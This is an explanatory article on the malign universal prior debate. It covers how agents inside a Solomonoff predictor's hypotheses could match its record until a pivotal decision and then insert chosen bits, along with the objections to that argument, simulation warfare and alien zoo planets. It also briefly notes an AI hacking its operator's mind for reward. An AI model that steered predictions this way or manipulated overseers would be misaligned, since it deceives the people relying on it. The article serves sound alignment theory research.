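# Benign induction and the simulation hypothesis

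## Universal prediction and what "benign" means

Benign induction is the problem in AI alignment theory of building a predictor that agents described inside its own hypotheses cannot steer. A predictor is any system that assigns probabilities to the next observations given the past ones (some authors write "inductor"). Jessica Taylor, in *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, illustrates the problem with a person in a sealed room who will think for a year and then write down some conclusions. People outside have a record of bits from a sensor, and the next bits from that sensor will be whatever the person writes. If they use a good enough predictor to predict those bits today, they get the results of a year's thinking at once. Taylor concedes that this is probably not the best way to use a predictor, but it makes a good demonstration.

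The worry is that some short explanations of the sensor's data describe a world whose inhabitants simulate the room, the sensor and everything around them. Those inhabitants, the keepers, can let the simulation match the real record until an important prediction and then insert bits of their choice. If such explanations carry enough weight, the predictor will output the keepers' message instead of the person's, and the people outside may act on it.

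The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made the original version of this argument. It concerns an idealized predictor that the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, and most of the dispute depends on the details of how that predictor works.

### The universal prior

A Bayesian reasoner starts with a probability for each hypothesis and revises those probabilities as data come in. How to choose the starting probabilities is an old puzzle. Solomonoff proposed treating every computer program that could generate the data as a hypothesis and giving a program of $\ell$ bits the weight $2^{-\ell}$, so each extra bit halves the weight. The rule is not entirely arbitrary, since $2^{-\ell}$ is also the probability that fair coin flips would spell out that particular program on a computer's input tape.

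The universal prior adds these weights up. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, writes the prior probability of a finite string of bits $x$ as

$$\lambda_U(x) = \sum_{p \in D_U(x)} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here $U$ is a universal machine, meaning a computer that can emulate any other. $D_U(x)$ is the set of programs that make $U$ print something beginning with $x$, leaving out any program that merely tacks spare bits onto a shorter one that already does the job. To predict the next bit, divide: the probability of a 1 after $x$ is $\lambda_U(x1)/\lambda_U(x)$. (The probabilities of 0 and 1 can sum to slightly less than one, because some programs stop printing. There are standard repairs, and nothing below depends on which one is right.)

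Neth gives the example of a run of zeros. In a language like Python, a two-line program can print zeros forever. A program that prints ten zeros and then ones forever fits the first ten observations equally well, but it needs a counter and a test, so it is longer and the prior gives it less weight. After ten zeros, a predictor with this prior therefore assigns a higher probability to another zero than to a one.

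To produce data from the real world, a program has to model a world and pick out the events in it that become the data. The rule for picking them out is the program's output channel, and it adds to the program's length. Mark Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, considers a predictor of what some person will type next. One program simulates the person and the immediate surroundings, another simulates the whole Earth, and another runs the universe from its beginning and then finds the right keyboard. Xu suspects that the universe takes fewer bits to specify than the Earth, because its initial conditions are simpler, although finding the keyboard then takes more bits. The Solomonoff prior does not penalize running time, so a short program can take a very long time to run.

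All three programs are versions of what we can call the ordinary hypothesis, the explanation the predictor's users have in mind. It consists of the world and a rule for reading off the sensor's data, with nobody tampering. Xu's list also has an entry for a different universe whose inhabitants, the keepers, simulate this one.

### Updating and the limit on total loss

After each observation, the predictor multiplies every hypothesis's weight by the probability it assigned to that observation, then rescales the weights to sum to one. Suppose a 10-bit hypothesis treats every bit as a coin flip, while a 30-bit hypothesis predicts every bit with certainty and is always right. The coin-flip hypothesis starts ahead by a factor of $2^{20}$, about a million. Each observation doubles the longer hypothesis's relative weight, offsetting one bit of its extra length. After 20 observations the two weights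 are equal, and after 30 the longer hypothesis leads by 1,024 to 1.

Two hypotheses therefore keep the ratio of weights they started with until their predictions differ, however much data comes in.

Theorists commonly measure a predictor's performance by its log loss. If the predictor gave probability $q$ to the bit that came, its loss on that bit is $-\log_2 q$. A correct and certain prediction has a loss of 0, a fifty-fifty guess has a loss of 1 bit, and a probability of 1/1,024 for what then happened has a loss of 10 bits. Because logarithms turn products into sums, the total loss over a sequence $x$ is $-\log_2$ of the probability that the predictor gave to $x$ as a whole.

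This makes it easy to prove a strong guarantee, which Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, derives for any predictor that mixes a list of hypotheses. Write $\mu_i(x)$ for the probability that hypothesis $i$ gives to the sequence and $w(i)$ for its prior weight. The mixture's probability is a sum of terms, none of them negative, so it is at least as large as any single term:

$$\xi(x) = \sum_j w(j)\,\mu_j(x) \;\geq\; w(i)\,\mu_i(x)$$

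Take $-\log_2$ of both sides, which reverses the inequality:

$$-\log_2 \xi(x) \;\leq\; -\log_2 \mu_i(x) \;-\; \log_2 w(i)$$

The left side is the mixture's total loss, and the first term on the right is the total loss of hypothesis $i$. So the mixture's extra loss over any hypothesis on the list is at most $-\log_2 w(i)$. The proof uses no assumption about where the data come from, so the bound holds for every finite sequence and every hypothesis on the list, including false ones.

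Suppose the ordinary hypothesis for the sealed room takes 300 bits to write down. (A realistic figure would surely be much larger, but the arithmetic is the same.) Its weight is only $2^{-300}$, yet the predictor's total loss will never exceed that hypothesis's by more than 300 bits. Over a million predictions, that averages at most 0.0003 bits each. If the ordinary hypothesis predicts perfectly, the predictor can give the true next bit a probability of one half or less on at most 300 occasions, since each adds at least one bit to its loss. It can give the true bit a probability of 1/1,024 or less on at most 30.

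This is a remarkable guarantee for a method that starts with no information, and it explains much of the universal prior's appeal. However, it limits only the total loss and doesn't specify which predictions that loss comes from.

### The choice of machine

The figure of 300 bits is meaningful only for a particular machine $U$, because different programs are short in different languages. Xu invents a dialect of Python in which programmers must type every letter and digit outside quotation marks ten times in a row, which makes almost every program about ten times longer. But Python's `exec` command runs any quoted text as a program, so a programmer can write `exec` the long way and put ordinary Python in quotation marks after it. This adds only about forty characters to any ordinary Python program.

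The same method works between any two universal machines. A program for one will run on the other with an interpreter in front of it, which adds no more than the interpreter's length. Theorists call this result the invariance theorem and often say that description length is objective "up to a constant".

Xu points out that the constant can be large, and Sterkenburg shows that the phrase guarantees little. For any two fixed machines, the two measures of complexity per bit converge as sequences get longer, but for a fixed sequence, the difference between the measures can be arbitrarily large, depending on the machines chosen. Neth makes the same point with the run of zeros. Solomonoff's mathematics allows what Neth calls "gruesome" machines, on which "ten zeros, then ones" is the shorter program, and a predictor built on such a machine may well predict a one next.

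The choice of machine matters a good deal for the worry about keepers, because the dispute is over the relative weight of two explanations that fit the same record, the ordinary one and the one with keepers. A shift of 20 bits in their relative length changes the ratio of their weights by a factor of about a million. The total-loss bound holds for any machine, though the number in it changes, but a claim that one explanation outweighs the other may fail when the machine changes.

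### Why nobody can run the ideal predictor

A more basic obstacle is that no computable predictor can do well on every computable sequence. The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed this in an argument published in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's program of inductive logic, and Sterkenburg gives a short version. Given any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by starting with an empty record and repeatedly adding whichever bit the predictor gives the lower probability, or either bit in a tie. The predictor gives every bit of this sequence a probability of at most one half, so it loses at least 1 bit per step and its total loss grows without limit. But the sequence is computable, because this procedure computes it, so some finite program predicts it perfectly. A predictor that kept the total-loss bound against all computable hypotheses would therefore have lost only a fixed amount on this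 sequence, so no computable predictor keeps that bound.

Leonid Levin, who made Solomonoff's ideas rigorous around 1970, worked with a wider class that includes programs that may stop producing output. With this class, a computer can approximate the probability of a whole string from below, as its estimate only rises towards the true value when it runs more programs for longer. A prediction is a ratio of two such probabilities, and the ratio cannot be approximated from below in the same way. As Sterkenburg explains, a computer can produce a series of guesses that converges to the right prediction, but a later guess may be worse than an earlier one.

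Getting an actual prediction requires stopping the computation at some point. If the stopping rule is computable, the result is an ordinary computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it. Sterkenburg concludes that there can be no universal prediction method, and adds that being an approximation of the ideal means little, because any computable predictor counts as one under some choice of universal machine and finite limits.

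Neth combines the two difficulties into a dilemma. When critics object that the prior depends on the choice of universal machine, defenders of Solomonoff's approach usually reply that different universal priors converge as data accumulate. When critics object that the prior is uncomputable, defenders usually point to computable approximations. But these approximations do not always converge with each other, so defenders cannot rely on both replies together.

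The ideal predictor is still useful to study. The total-loss bound holds for any list of hypotheses, including a finite list of programs capped in length and running time. A mixture over such a finite list is computable, but the guarantee no longer covers programs outside the list. But an argument about the ideal, whether reassuring or alarming, needs a further step before it applies to anything somebody could build. Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, takes Christiano's argument seriously for the ideal and leaves open whether it applies to any approximation.

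### Bostrom's argument and the predictor's question

The idea that observations might come from a simulation is much better known from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who published his simulation argument in 2003. Suppose a fraction $f$ of civilizations like ours reach a stage at which they could simulate their own ancestors in detail, and that those which reach it run $N$ such simulations each on average. If a simulated history contains about as many people as a real one, the share of people with experiences like ours who live in simulations is

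$$\frac{fN}{fN + 1}$$

With $f$ at one in a hundred and $N$ at a thousand, that is already 91%. Bostrom concludes that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilizations reach that stage, or almost none that reach it run many such simulations, or we almost certainly live in one. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ* he draws the corollary that people who see a significant chance of their descendants running ancestor-simulations are wrong, unless they are in a simulation already. (He and Marcin Kulczycki published a repair to the argument in 2011, which leaves the conclusion standing.)

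Bostrom's argument is based on comparing how many people live inside and outside simulations. A predictor with the universal prior instead gives a weight to each program that could have produced the bits it has seen, and uses those weights to assign probabilities to what comes next. A program that describes a simulated Earth is one of these candidates, and it gets more weight the shorter it is and the better it fits the data.

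If the keepers never interfere, a program that describes their simulation makes the same predictions as the ordinary hypothesis, so it makes no practical difference which has more weight. Someone could be almost sure of living in a simulation and still predict tomorrow's weather exactly as before. The simulation matters to a predictor only if its data will at some point differ from the data in an untouched world. The argument does not require ancestor-simulations, or even computers. The keepers may live in a universe with quite different physics, or they may run a zoo, a real planet that they have arranged to look like a naturally evolved one.

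### Benign and malign

A predictor is malign if agents described inside its hypotheses steer its outputs, and benign otherwise. The ordinary hypothesis for the sealed room also describes an agent, the person in the room, whose choices affect the output. This doesn't count as steering, because the users asked for that person's words. The keepers do steer, because they influence the output through a hypothesis the users never intended and pick the bits for their effect on whoever reads the prediction.

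Usage of "malign" varies in the literature. Xu calls the universal prior malign because many of its programs contain agents with preferences, who will try to influence it and will succeed. Wyeth uses the word for a prior containing adversarial agents who might attempt "acausal attacks", in which they gain influence over a world they cannot causally affect, purely because a predictor there takes them into account. Under the definition above, containing such agents is not enough to make a prior malign. The universal prior contains every program, so it contains hostile agents of every sort, but nearly all of them have far too little weight to matter. The dispute is over whether any could get enough weight. One possible source is the anthropic update, the advantage gained by assuming that somebody is using the data in this kind of predictor to make an important decision.

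Michael Cohen's *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019) initially used "benign" in a different sense, for an agent with no incentive to seek power outside a sealed box. Wei Dai objected that this matched neither the informal meaning nor any earlier technical one, and that such an agent might still hack its operator's mind to get maximum reward. Cohen awarded Dai a small prize for the objection, and the paper's later title uses "unambitious" instead, the property he had formally proved.

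Malignity is different from inaccuracy, though the two are easy to confuse. With too little data, the predictor for the sealed room might output a garbled page, or a confident answer that the person would never have written. Such errors may do harm, but nobody chose them, and more data will tend to correct them. A malign predictor could have an excellent record, because keepers who want their hypothesis to retain its weight have strong reason to reproduce the true data faithfully until a pivotal prediction, one on which people will base a decision with large consequences. A good track record is therefore much weaker evidence against malignity than against inaccuracy.

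Misuse is a separate problem. Suppose the person in the room really is going to write down the design of a weapon, and the predictor outputs that design a year early to someone who builds it. The predictor has worked as intended, and the fault lies with its user. It is just as benign as it would be if the user had destroyed the design.

A predictor that is malign and also right is an awkward case. Wyeth used to resist the whole argument on the grounds that if a sound reasoner expects the keepers of a simulation to interfere, then perhaps people should expect it too, and there has been no attack. The definition does not settle this. If the data come from a simulation and the keepers are about to alter them, a forecast of the altered bits is accurate even though the keepers have steered it. The same forecast is false if the room and the person are real and untouched, yet the two situations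 produce exactly the same record up to the moment of the alteration.

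## The argument that short programs contain agents who steer predictions

Christiano set out the argument in a 2016 blog post, *What does the universal prior actually look like?* He imagines connecting a camera to a predictor with the universal prior and using its forecasts for decisions with real economic consequences. The ordinary hypothesis for the camera's record is not especially short. Besides the laws of physics, it has to pick out one camera on one planet and specify how events inside that camera become bits. That leaves room for a shorter program, and Christiano thinks there probably is one. His reasoning comes down to five premises:

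1. Some very short programs describe universes in which life evolves.
2. Some of the inhabitants work out the laws of their universe, see that those laws are simple, and conclude that programs describing their universe carry a lot of weight in some versions of the universal prior.
3. They find output channels they can control, meaning places in their universe from which a short program might read its output.
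4. They work out what data people elsewhere are giving to such predictors before important decisions, and write that data into the channels.
5. When a pivotal prediction comes, some of them write something else.

If programs like these are short enough, they outweigh the ordinary hypothesis just when people most depend on the predictor. The inhabitants who steer the predictions are the keepers. In this version, they don't need to run a copy of the camera, as long as they know its record and can write it out.

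A chain like this looks very improbable, but even a large improbability is equivalent to only a few extra bits of program length, because each bit halves a program's weight. Suppose that only one in a thousand such universes has inhabitants who would bother. The programs with such inhabitants then lose a factor of a thousand in total weight, about the same as if each were 10 bits longer. Locating one camera in the universe takes far more bits than that. The 10 bits may still matter, because the outcome depends on the difference between two lengths, and that difference could be smaller than 10 bits.

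### A universe with life and a channel within reach

Xu estimates how little code a universe with agents might take by using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a fixed rule about their neighbours. Programmers who compete to write short code have implemented the game in 6, 32, 39 or 96 bytes, depending on the language. Xu takes the smallest figure, reasoning that keepers can concentrate on predictors whose language suits them. He adds 8 bytes for a starting pattern in an eight-by-eight square and 2 bytes for an instruction to read a certain cell at regular intervals. The total is about 16 bytes, or 128 bits, and Xu gives 10 to 1,000 bytes as a reasonable range.

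The starting pattern is the weakest part of this estimate. Xu's evidence is that a pattern of ten cells can grow forever and that a pattern of twelve cells can copy itself in a related game. This falls far short of showing that one of the $2^{64}$ patterns in an eight-by-eight square leads to intelligent life. Christiano's guess is even lower, at "a few tens of bits" for the whole arrangement. He expects that Turing machines (simple abstract computers) with only two to four internal states can produce universes hospitable to life.

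In either case, the program contains rules and a starting state but no description of an agent. The agents arise when the program runs. The universal prior doesn't penalize running time, so life can take arbitrarily long to evolve, spread and gain control of much of its universe.

Once the inhabitants understand their physics completely, they can write their universe as a program in many languages and see which languages make it short. They can then list the ways somebody might read bits out of such a universe, rank them by simplicity, and take control of the simplest ones within reach, without being told which one is right. People could in principle do the same. Xu describes a program that simulates our universe and, every hour from 2100 on, prints a 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and a 0 otherwise. Whoever moved the iron would control the program's output. This program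 is too long to have much weight, but there are surely shorter ones whose output people could influence.

The inhabitants will be unable to control many of the simplest channels. In the Game of Life, the easiest cell to specify is one that is on at the start, read from the first tick, and the inhabitants arrive far too late to affect its early states. The ordinary hypothesis has a similar difficulty, because nobody built a camera until almost 14 billion years after the Big Bang. It must also specify when to start reading, and picking out an arbitrary second from that span takes about 59 bits. The inhabitants' start time may take fewer bits to specify, because any sufficiently late moment will do and some late moments have short descriptions, such as tick number $10^{100}$. A program could also start reading when some pattern appears that would never occur naturally.

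Wyeth credits the researcher Abram Demski with the worry that specifying a very late time may take too many bits. This worry is correct for a typical late time, since a random hundred-digit number takes about 332 bits. It is less of a problem for agents who can wait for a round number, which takes fewer bits to specify.

### Why the later change needs no extra code

A program that prints ten zeros and then ones is longer than one that prints only zeros. We might similarly expect a program that predicts accurately up to some point and then turns malign to be longer than one that stays accurate, and therefore less favored.

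Xu replies that the program doesn't specify the switch. It consists of physics, a starting state and a channel. A program that simulates our universe from the Big Bang likewise has no line of code for the invention of the camera, though cameras appear when it runs. The keepers decide to be accurate first and interfere later, and they choose when to switch by looking for the prediction that matters most to them.

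The change adds no code, but it does reduce the probability behind the altered prediction. Christiano expects that some keepers would send accurate data forever, and their programs contribute nothing to that prediction. If the keepers in half of the universes that have them eventually interfere, the probability is halved, which is equivalent to making the program one bit longer. If the keepers in only one in 32 do, the reduction is equivalent to five bits.

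If the keepers send a bit that differs from the true one, their program has made a definite error and also drops out of contention, so each program can do this only once. Christiano describes this as giving up weight in the prior in exchange for influence. The loss may not matter to keepers who only wanted to affect one decision.

### The anthropic update

The keepers have a short program and a channel, but they still have to send the right data. There are $2^n$ possible records of $n$ bits. Keepers who chose one at random would almost never match the camera, and the predictor would discard their program within the first few dozen bits. They need a way to narrow the possibilities.

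Christiano defines $q$ as the distribution of data that people feed into systems using the universal prior $p$ to make important decisions, weighted by importance. The keepers try to send samples from $q$. The blogger nostalgebraist (2024) quotes Christiano's account of the procedure in *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* The inhabitants look across universes for spots where someone is using the prior to make important decisions. They pick one at random, favouring spots that matter most to them and spots where their own universe has a lot of weight. Then they write out the bits they expect someone to observe there.

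Suppose a universe contains 1,024 cameras, all equally hard to describe, and only one of them supplies a predictor that someone will use for an important decision. The ordinary hypothesis needs 10 bits to specify that camera. Keepers who have searched the universe already know which camera matters, so their choice adds no bits. If two cameras matter, the keepers can pick one at random, which adds one bit. This reduction in bits is the anthropic update. Taylor describes the original problem as the fact that agents can make this update but Solomonoff induction cannot make it on its own.

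The universal prior's hypotheses describe a stream of data but not what the data are for. Wyeth gives the example of observations from inside a star or a random cloud of dust, which the prior treats as no stranger than observations from a robot's sensor. People who build a predictor know that its data come from somewhere with people in it, but the prior does not include this knowledge.

Christiano also argues that more data will not, on average, drive the keepers out. Let $w$ be the total weight in $p$ of programs whose keepers send samples from $q$. After the predictor has seen a record $x$, their share of the remaining weight is $w\,q(x)/p(x)$. Take the logarithm and average over records drawn from $q$:

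$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\!\left[\log_2 \frac{w\,q(x)}{p(x)}\right] = \log_2 w + \mathbb{E}_{q}\!\left[\log_2 \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\right] \;\geq\; \log_2 w$$

The second term cannot be negative, because no distribution predicts data drawn from $q$ better on average than $q$ itself. So, in expectation, the logarithm of the keepers' share stays level or rises, however long the record. This is closely related to the guarantee on total loss, which holds only if $p$ continues to give $q$ significant weight.

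The average is over all the important uses of $p$, so the keepers may do badly on any particular one. They will also do badly on unimportant uses, since they put their effort elsewhere. The inequality does not determine whether the share ends up near one or stays near $w$, which depends on the competition. Christiano guesses that $w$ is more than one in a million or one in a billion, assuming that someone is using $p$ for something interesting, and calls this "an absurdly high number".

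The update takes into account the predictor's language, or universal machine, as well as importance. Keepers can ignore predictors whose language gives the keepers' universe hardly any weight, because they gain nothing from them. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a language that suits any given group of keepers. By ignoring the rest, the keepers can put a million to a billion times as much weight on each universe they care about, a gain of 20 to 30 bits.

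One critic argued that this part of the saving cancels out, because inhabitants of a universe that is simple in one language would be less motivated to influence predictors built on another. Christiano replied that the inhabitants target predictors that use the language in which their own universe is simple. If our predictor is one of these, the hypothesis that they steer its predictions doesn't have to specify the language separately, while the ordinary hypothesis has to specify it as part of picking out our predictor. The critic then accepted that the saving was real.

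### Adding up the bits

Both kinds of program have to pick out this universe, which takes $W$ bits, and pick out this predictor from others like it, which takes $R$ bits. The remaining bit counts differ, and the participants have offered numbers for most of them. Christiano supposes, for illustration, that one string in a quadrillion is worth influencing, which gives about 50 bits. He also suggests that a civilization might have only a 1% chance of making the attempt, which gives about 7 bits.

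| Cost in bits | Ordinary hypothesis | Keepers, with Xu's 16 bytes | Keepers, with Christiano's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The keepers' universe and channel | 0 | 128 | 20 to 30 |
| Their decision to act | 0 | 7 | included above |
| This universe | $W$ | $W$ | $W$ |
| The data matter for a decision | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| The predictor uses this version of the prior | 20 to 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Which of the remaining predictors | $R$ | $R$ | $R$ |
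| Total, apart from $W$ and $R$ | 70 to 80 | 135 | 20 to 30 |

Every figure here is a guess. Christiano and Xu give them in different places and do not add them up, so the totals only illustrate how the comparison works. With Xu's 16 bytes, the ordinary hypothesis is ahead by 55 to 65 bits, a factor of more than ten quadrillion, but with Christiano's guess about the keepers' initial weight, the keepers are ahead by 40 to 60 bits, a factor of at least a trillion.

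The result is easy to change. At the bottom of Xu's range, 10 bytes, the ordinary hypothesis leads by only 7 to 17 bits, and at the top it leads by almost 8,000. The result also depends on where the keepers live. Christiano points out that the ordinary hypothesis already has to specify a universe that can support life, so the bits needed for this may cancel. If the keepers live in a distant part of our own universe, or in its distant future, their hypothesis needs bits for their channel and their decision but not for a second universe. With Xu's 2 bytes for the channel, the total is 23 bits, and their hypothesis leads by about 50.

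The 50 bits for importance may be too low, since Christiano's example concerns places on Earth, and keepers can also skip lifeless planets. If one planet in a billion had life, that would save them another 30 bits. Wyeth relies mostly on this saving, and reduces the question to whether the physics of the keepers' universe takes more bits to specify than a pointer to our predictor. He isn't sure which is longer, but he argues that the pointer can't be much longer than the physics. The keepers' universe fills up with intelligent life, so its physics should already provide a short way to specify intelligence, and intelligence makes our planet easy to point to.

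Xu reaches a confident conclusion by a different route. The data that a predictor would have before an important decision might amount to a megabyte, which Xu thinks rules out programs shorter than a million bytes. A universe with agents takes at most 1,000 of those bytes, which leaves plenty of room to specify keepers who care about this particular decision. This is the weakest step in Xu's version, and he acknowledges "some cart-horse issues" with it. A megabyte of data doesn't need a megabyte-long program if the data have regularities, and a simulation of the universe might produce the data from a far shorter one. Each extra byte used to specify the keepers also divides their weight by 256, however long the record is, and they compete with an ordinary hypothesis that doesn't need to specify them.

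The 7 bits for acting with 1% probability also drew an objection from Michael Cohen. He argued that a civilization that attempts something only one time in a hundred uses fewer resources but also gets less benefit, just as a 1% chance of buying $100 shoes costs a dollar on average but delivers only a hundredth of a pair. Christiano answered that influence is not proportional to weight. If keepers start with 1,000 times the weight of the ordinary hypothesis, they control 99.9% of the prediction, and after giving up half of that weight they still control 99.8%. This is correct but only helps keepers who are already far ahead. Keepers who start level with the ordinary hypothesis and act one time in a hundred end up with about 1% of the prediction.

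### Whether the keepers can know what they are writing

Cohen mainly objects to the premise that inhabitants can find a channel and control it. He considers a Turing machine with an input tape of random bits, several work tapes and an output tape. The inhabitants are patterns on the work tapes. The machine can write to the output tape but never reads it, so nothing written there affects the inhabitants. They might discover every law of their own world and still have no evidence about what the machine writes to the output tape.

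In Cohen's prior, for every machine with an instruction to write a 1 in some circumstance, an equally likely machine writes a 0 in the same circumstance, so the inhabitants' world has no special place from which output comes. Cohen regards it as superstition if they treat some striking location as an output channel. Reasonable agents would not spend resources on it, so a program whose inhabitants do needs extra bits to make them behave that way, and their intelligence contributes little.

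He adds that if the inhabitants believe someone is running their program and will stop when its output fails to match the data, their best policy is to carry on as they are. What they have been doing has evidently worked, and a deliberate false prediction would end their world.

Christiano replied with a story about a civilization that suspects it exists only in the reasoning of someone thinking about the universal prior. Nobody is running this civilization's program, so nobody can switch it off. Whether the inhabitants then have any reason to act depends on their motives. They aim at channels that have not started yet and don't suppose that their output has been matching a camera all along. Similarly, the ordinary hypothesis reads nothing until someone builds the camera.

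The keepers can steer the prediction despite the symmetry between 0 and 1. Suppose the camera's record so far is 0110 and the keepers want the predictor to expect a 1 next. They write 01101 into a channel, perhaps as high-energy photons of two frequencies. If they guessed wrongly which frequency the program reads as a 1, its output is 10010, which disagrees with the record from the first bit, so the predictor has already eliminated it. Any program that has read their signal and is still in contention reads it the way they intended. A wrong guess therefore reduces their weight but does not push the prediction in the wrong direction.

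In most of his reply, Christiano compares the keepers' signal, or beacon, with the camera. The camera's maker also knew nothing about the output tape. An ordinary program has to read the camera's record from something like the magnetization of a piece of a hard drive on a moving planet, which takes many additional instructions. Only a tiny fraction of the ways to extend a given physics so that it prints something will print this record.

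Keepers who know the physics of their universe can improve on that fraction. If their universe were the Game of Life, they could write the whole record into successive states of a single cell. They could also make a vast number of copies, write near the region where the universe began, or use many encodings at once. They can't know which copy a program will read, but they only need the programs that read any of the copies to have more total weight than the programs that read a camera.

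Christiano sees two advantages for the camera. It comes earlier in history, and less is going on in its world, so a program that looks for something interesting and reads from it might find the camera sooner. He considers both advantages small. His comparison seems to me to answer Cohen's claim of impossibility, because ignorance of the output rule affects the camera and the beacon alike. It does not establish how large the beacon's advantage is, since neither side measured the fraction of programs that would read from each.

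### Making the update without agents

Cohen had another objection, which doesn't depend on what the keepers can know. If the anthropic update is valuable, a program could make it directly. It would go through the same prior, keep only the data that matter to people making important decisions, and output samples from them. This program would get the same savings as the keepers, but with nobody inside who might later change the data. If it were shorter than the keepers' program, the predictor would gain from the update and remain benign.

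Christiano had anticipated this. Writing such a program requires defining the prior $p$ in the language on which $p$ is based, and he expects that to take far more bits than specifying a universe with agents. He notes that even simple interpreters are much longer than the simplest universes in the same language. Cohen thinks the keepers face the same overhead, because advanced civilizations can only live in universes that support general computation. He therefore expects universes that organize themselves into simple computations to be at least as common as those that organize themselves into life.

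At the end of a long exchange, Cohen gave central estimates for the keepers' route that total 96 bits: 18 for agents to emerge, 18 for the output to start only once they could influence it, 40 for them to make good guesses about a channel, 15 for them to decide to send the updated data, and 5 for them to interfere later. He put the direct program at 30 bits, with a range from 18 to 100, so his central estimates favor it by 66 bits.

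Christiano questioned the last two steps. Together they come to 20 bits, so only about one civilization in a million makes the attempt, a figure he called surprisingly low but not totally indefensible. He also thought the comparison unfair. The direct program searches many universes for important predictors, while Cohen's keepers have to rely on a program that reads one channel in one universe. A fairer comparison would use a program that searches many universes for signals deliberately made easy to find. Christiano thought it extremely likely that such signals are easier to specify than "an important predictor".

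Cohen agreed that a search of this kind would save many bits. He lowered his estimate for finding a channel from 40 bits to 25, and his very preliminary guess was that the two searches would come within 8 to 15 bits of each other. The dispute had started over whether keepers could exert any deliberate control, but by the end it was about a few tens of bits, and neither of them had written out either program.

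### Keepers who cannot compute the prior

Nostalgebraist raises a difficulty that none of these estimates includes. The universal prior is uncomputable, and the keepers live inside computer programs, so they cannot calculate the prior or simulate anyone who uses it exactly. If they search computable universes for users of the prior, they will find only people using approximations.

The argument treats influence over the true prior as influence over people's decisions. The keepers' behaviour affects the true prior because their program is part of it, but no one in the universes they can search makes decisions with the true prior. The people there use some practical method, which may give the keepers' program no weight, especially if the method favours programs that run quickly.

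Self-reference is also a problem. Suppose the keepers simulate a world in which a predictor runs many programs, including their own. The simulation contains a copy of them, along with galaxies and other irrelevant programs, so it runs much more slowly than their own world. Nostalgebraist argues that by the time they see the predictor read their output, that output will lie in their own distant past. They could reason about the predictor's future instead of simulating it, but they would then have to forecast events in another world over an extremely long period.

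A commenter replied that people often influence a process they cannot reproduce. For example, one of ten experts advising a government can guess how officials will decide whom to trust, and can exploit that without building a copy of the government and the other nine experts. On this view, it is reasonable to assume that the keepers approximate the prior well and to work out the consequences, as theorists do with other idealizations.

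Nostalgebraist replied that some idealizations fail no matter how small the error is. For example, a model that ignores the extremely thin layer of air clinging to an aircraft wing gets the forces on the wing badly wrong. Idealizing a prior that contains agents who are calculating that same prior might fail in the same way.

The commenter's example shows that steering a process can take less than running it. It doesn't show that this is true of a prior that includes every program, and nostalgebraist thinks the whole argument depends on whether it is. The keepers have to guess how distant people will approximate the prior, and wrong guesses use up weight. Some will presumably guess right, but none of the estimates above includes a figure for how rare they are.

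### A weaker claim, and the constants

In 2018 Vlad Mikulik restated the argument with fewer assumptions. He assumes that, for some strings, a machine that simulates a reasoner who decides to output the string takes fewer bits to specify than the string's intended generator, which corresponds to the ordinary hypothesis. If so, most of the prior probability of those strings comes from machines that contain reasoners.

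A program could describe a reasoner directly instead of relying on one to evolve. If the string's ordinary description is long enough, a shorter program can contain a reasoner with simple goals. Because the prior ignores running time, this reasoner can search an enormous number of civilizations for one that is open to influence. Mikulik treats Christiano's evolved civilizations as a more concrete route to the same result. They also support the stronger claim that altered strings can have roughly the same probability as true ones across a wide range of cases.

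Mikulik was mostly convinced that the prior contains at least some effect of this kind. He doubted that it affects most strings, and he also doubted that keepers would put in much effort, since hardly anyone would use the true prior. Xu similarly describes the argument as closer to a claim that a suitable universe exists than to a claim about universes in general. The existence of one such universe is fairly easy to believe in, since there are infinitely many programs. But someone using one camera to make one decision needs to know whether the keepers outweigh the ordinary hypothesis for that camera's record.

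A reader of Mikulik's restatement objected that a program containing an agent must be longer than one that specifies a record directly, because it has to specify both the agent and the particular record the agent aims at. Christiano answered with the anthropic update, in which the agent picks the record from the much smaller set of records worth influencing instead of specifying it from scratch.

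The reader then made a better version of the objection, arguing that if predicting some data is unusually useful, there should be a simple reason, and that reason should provide a short way to compute the data without any agents. Christiano disagreed, arguing that a camera a robot uses to make decisions is no simpler than any other place on Earth, only more important. But he allowed that a direct description of importance might be shorter than a program containing agents, and he agreed that "the entire game is in the constants". Those constants depend on the choice of universal machine, and nobody in these exchanges calculated them for a particular one.

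## Simulated copies and physical zoos

Christiano's keepers gain the anthropic update because the universal prior doesn't represent the predictor as part of a world with people in it. One possible fix is a predictor that represents itself from the start as a physical computer in such a world, receiving bits from a sensor. It would assign a probability to being each of the computers it might be. Researchers call this naturalized induction.

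In *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, Taylor supposes that somebody has invented such a method and that it works, and finds a new problem, "simulation warfare". In the sealed room example, $x$ is the sensor's record so far. Somewhere in the universe, alien civilizations spend part of their resources coming up with plausible values for $x$. They also build many naturalized predictors, feed each one $x$, and follow it with bits $y$ that they choose. These bits could be a manipulative message that would let the aliens take over the humans' system if the humans' predictor printed it.

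The humans' predictor has also received $x$, and it has to estimate which of the machines with this history it is. If the aliens guess $x$ well, most of these machines belong to them and receive $y$ next. The knowledge that the predictor's designers added to protect it therefore leads it to give $y$ a high probability.

These aliens don't need an output channel and can live in our own universe, but they have to get $x$ right, bit for bit. Each bit they can't predict halves the number of copies that still match the humans' record. A trillion copies, about $2^{40}$, would run out after about 40 unpredictable bits, roughly the information in eight random letters. Any real camera produces far more noise than that, so the aliens need to know or work out almost the whole record. A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* suggested that a civilization arising later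 in the users' own universe could reuse the records of what the users fed to their predictor.

### Real planets with hidden interventions

A naturalized predictor could perhaps ignore simulations because they are not real, and Taylor allows that there may be some way to tell a simulated human from a real one. In that case, the aliens can use physical zoos instead, and there are enough galaxies to hold a great many of them. On each zoo planet, a living person sits in a room and writes down some conclusions, which an ordinary sensor records. Nanobots too small for the inhabitants to notice influence what the person writes when an important decision depends on it. If there are enough zoos, then on most physical Earths the predictor receives bits that aliens chose.

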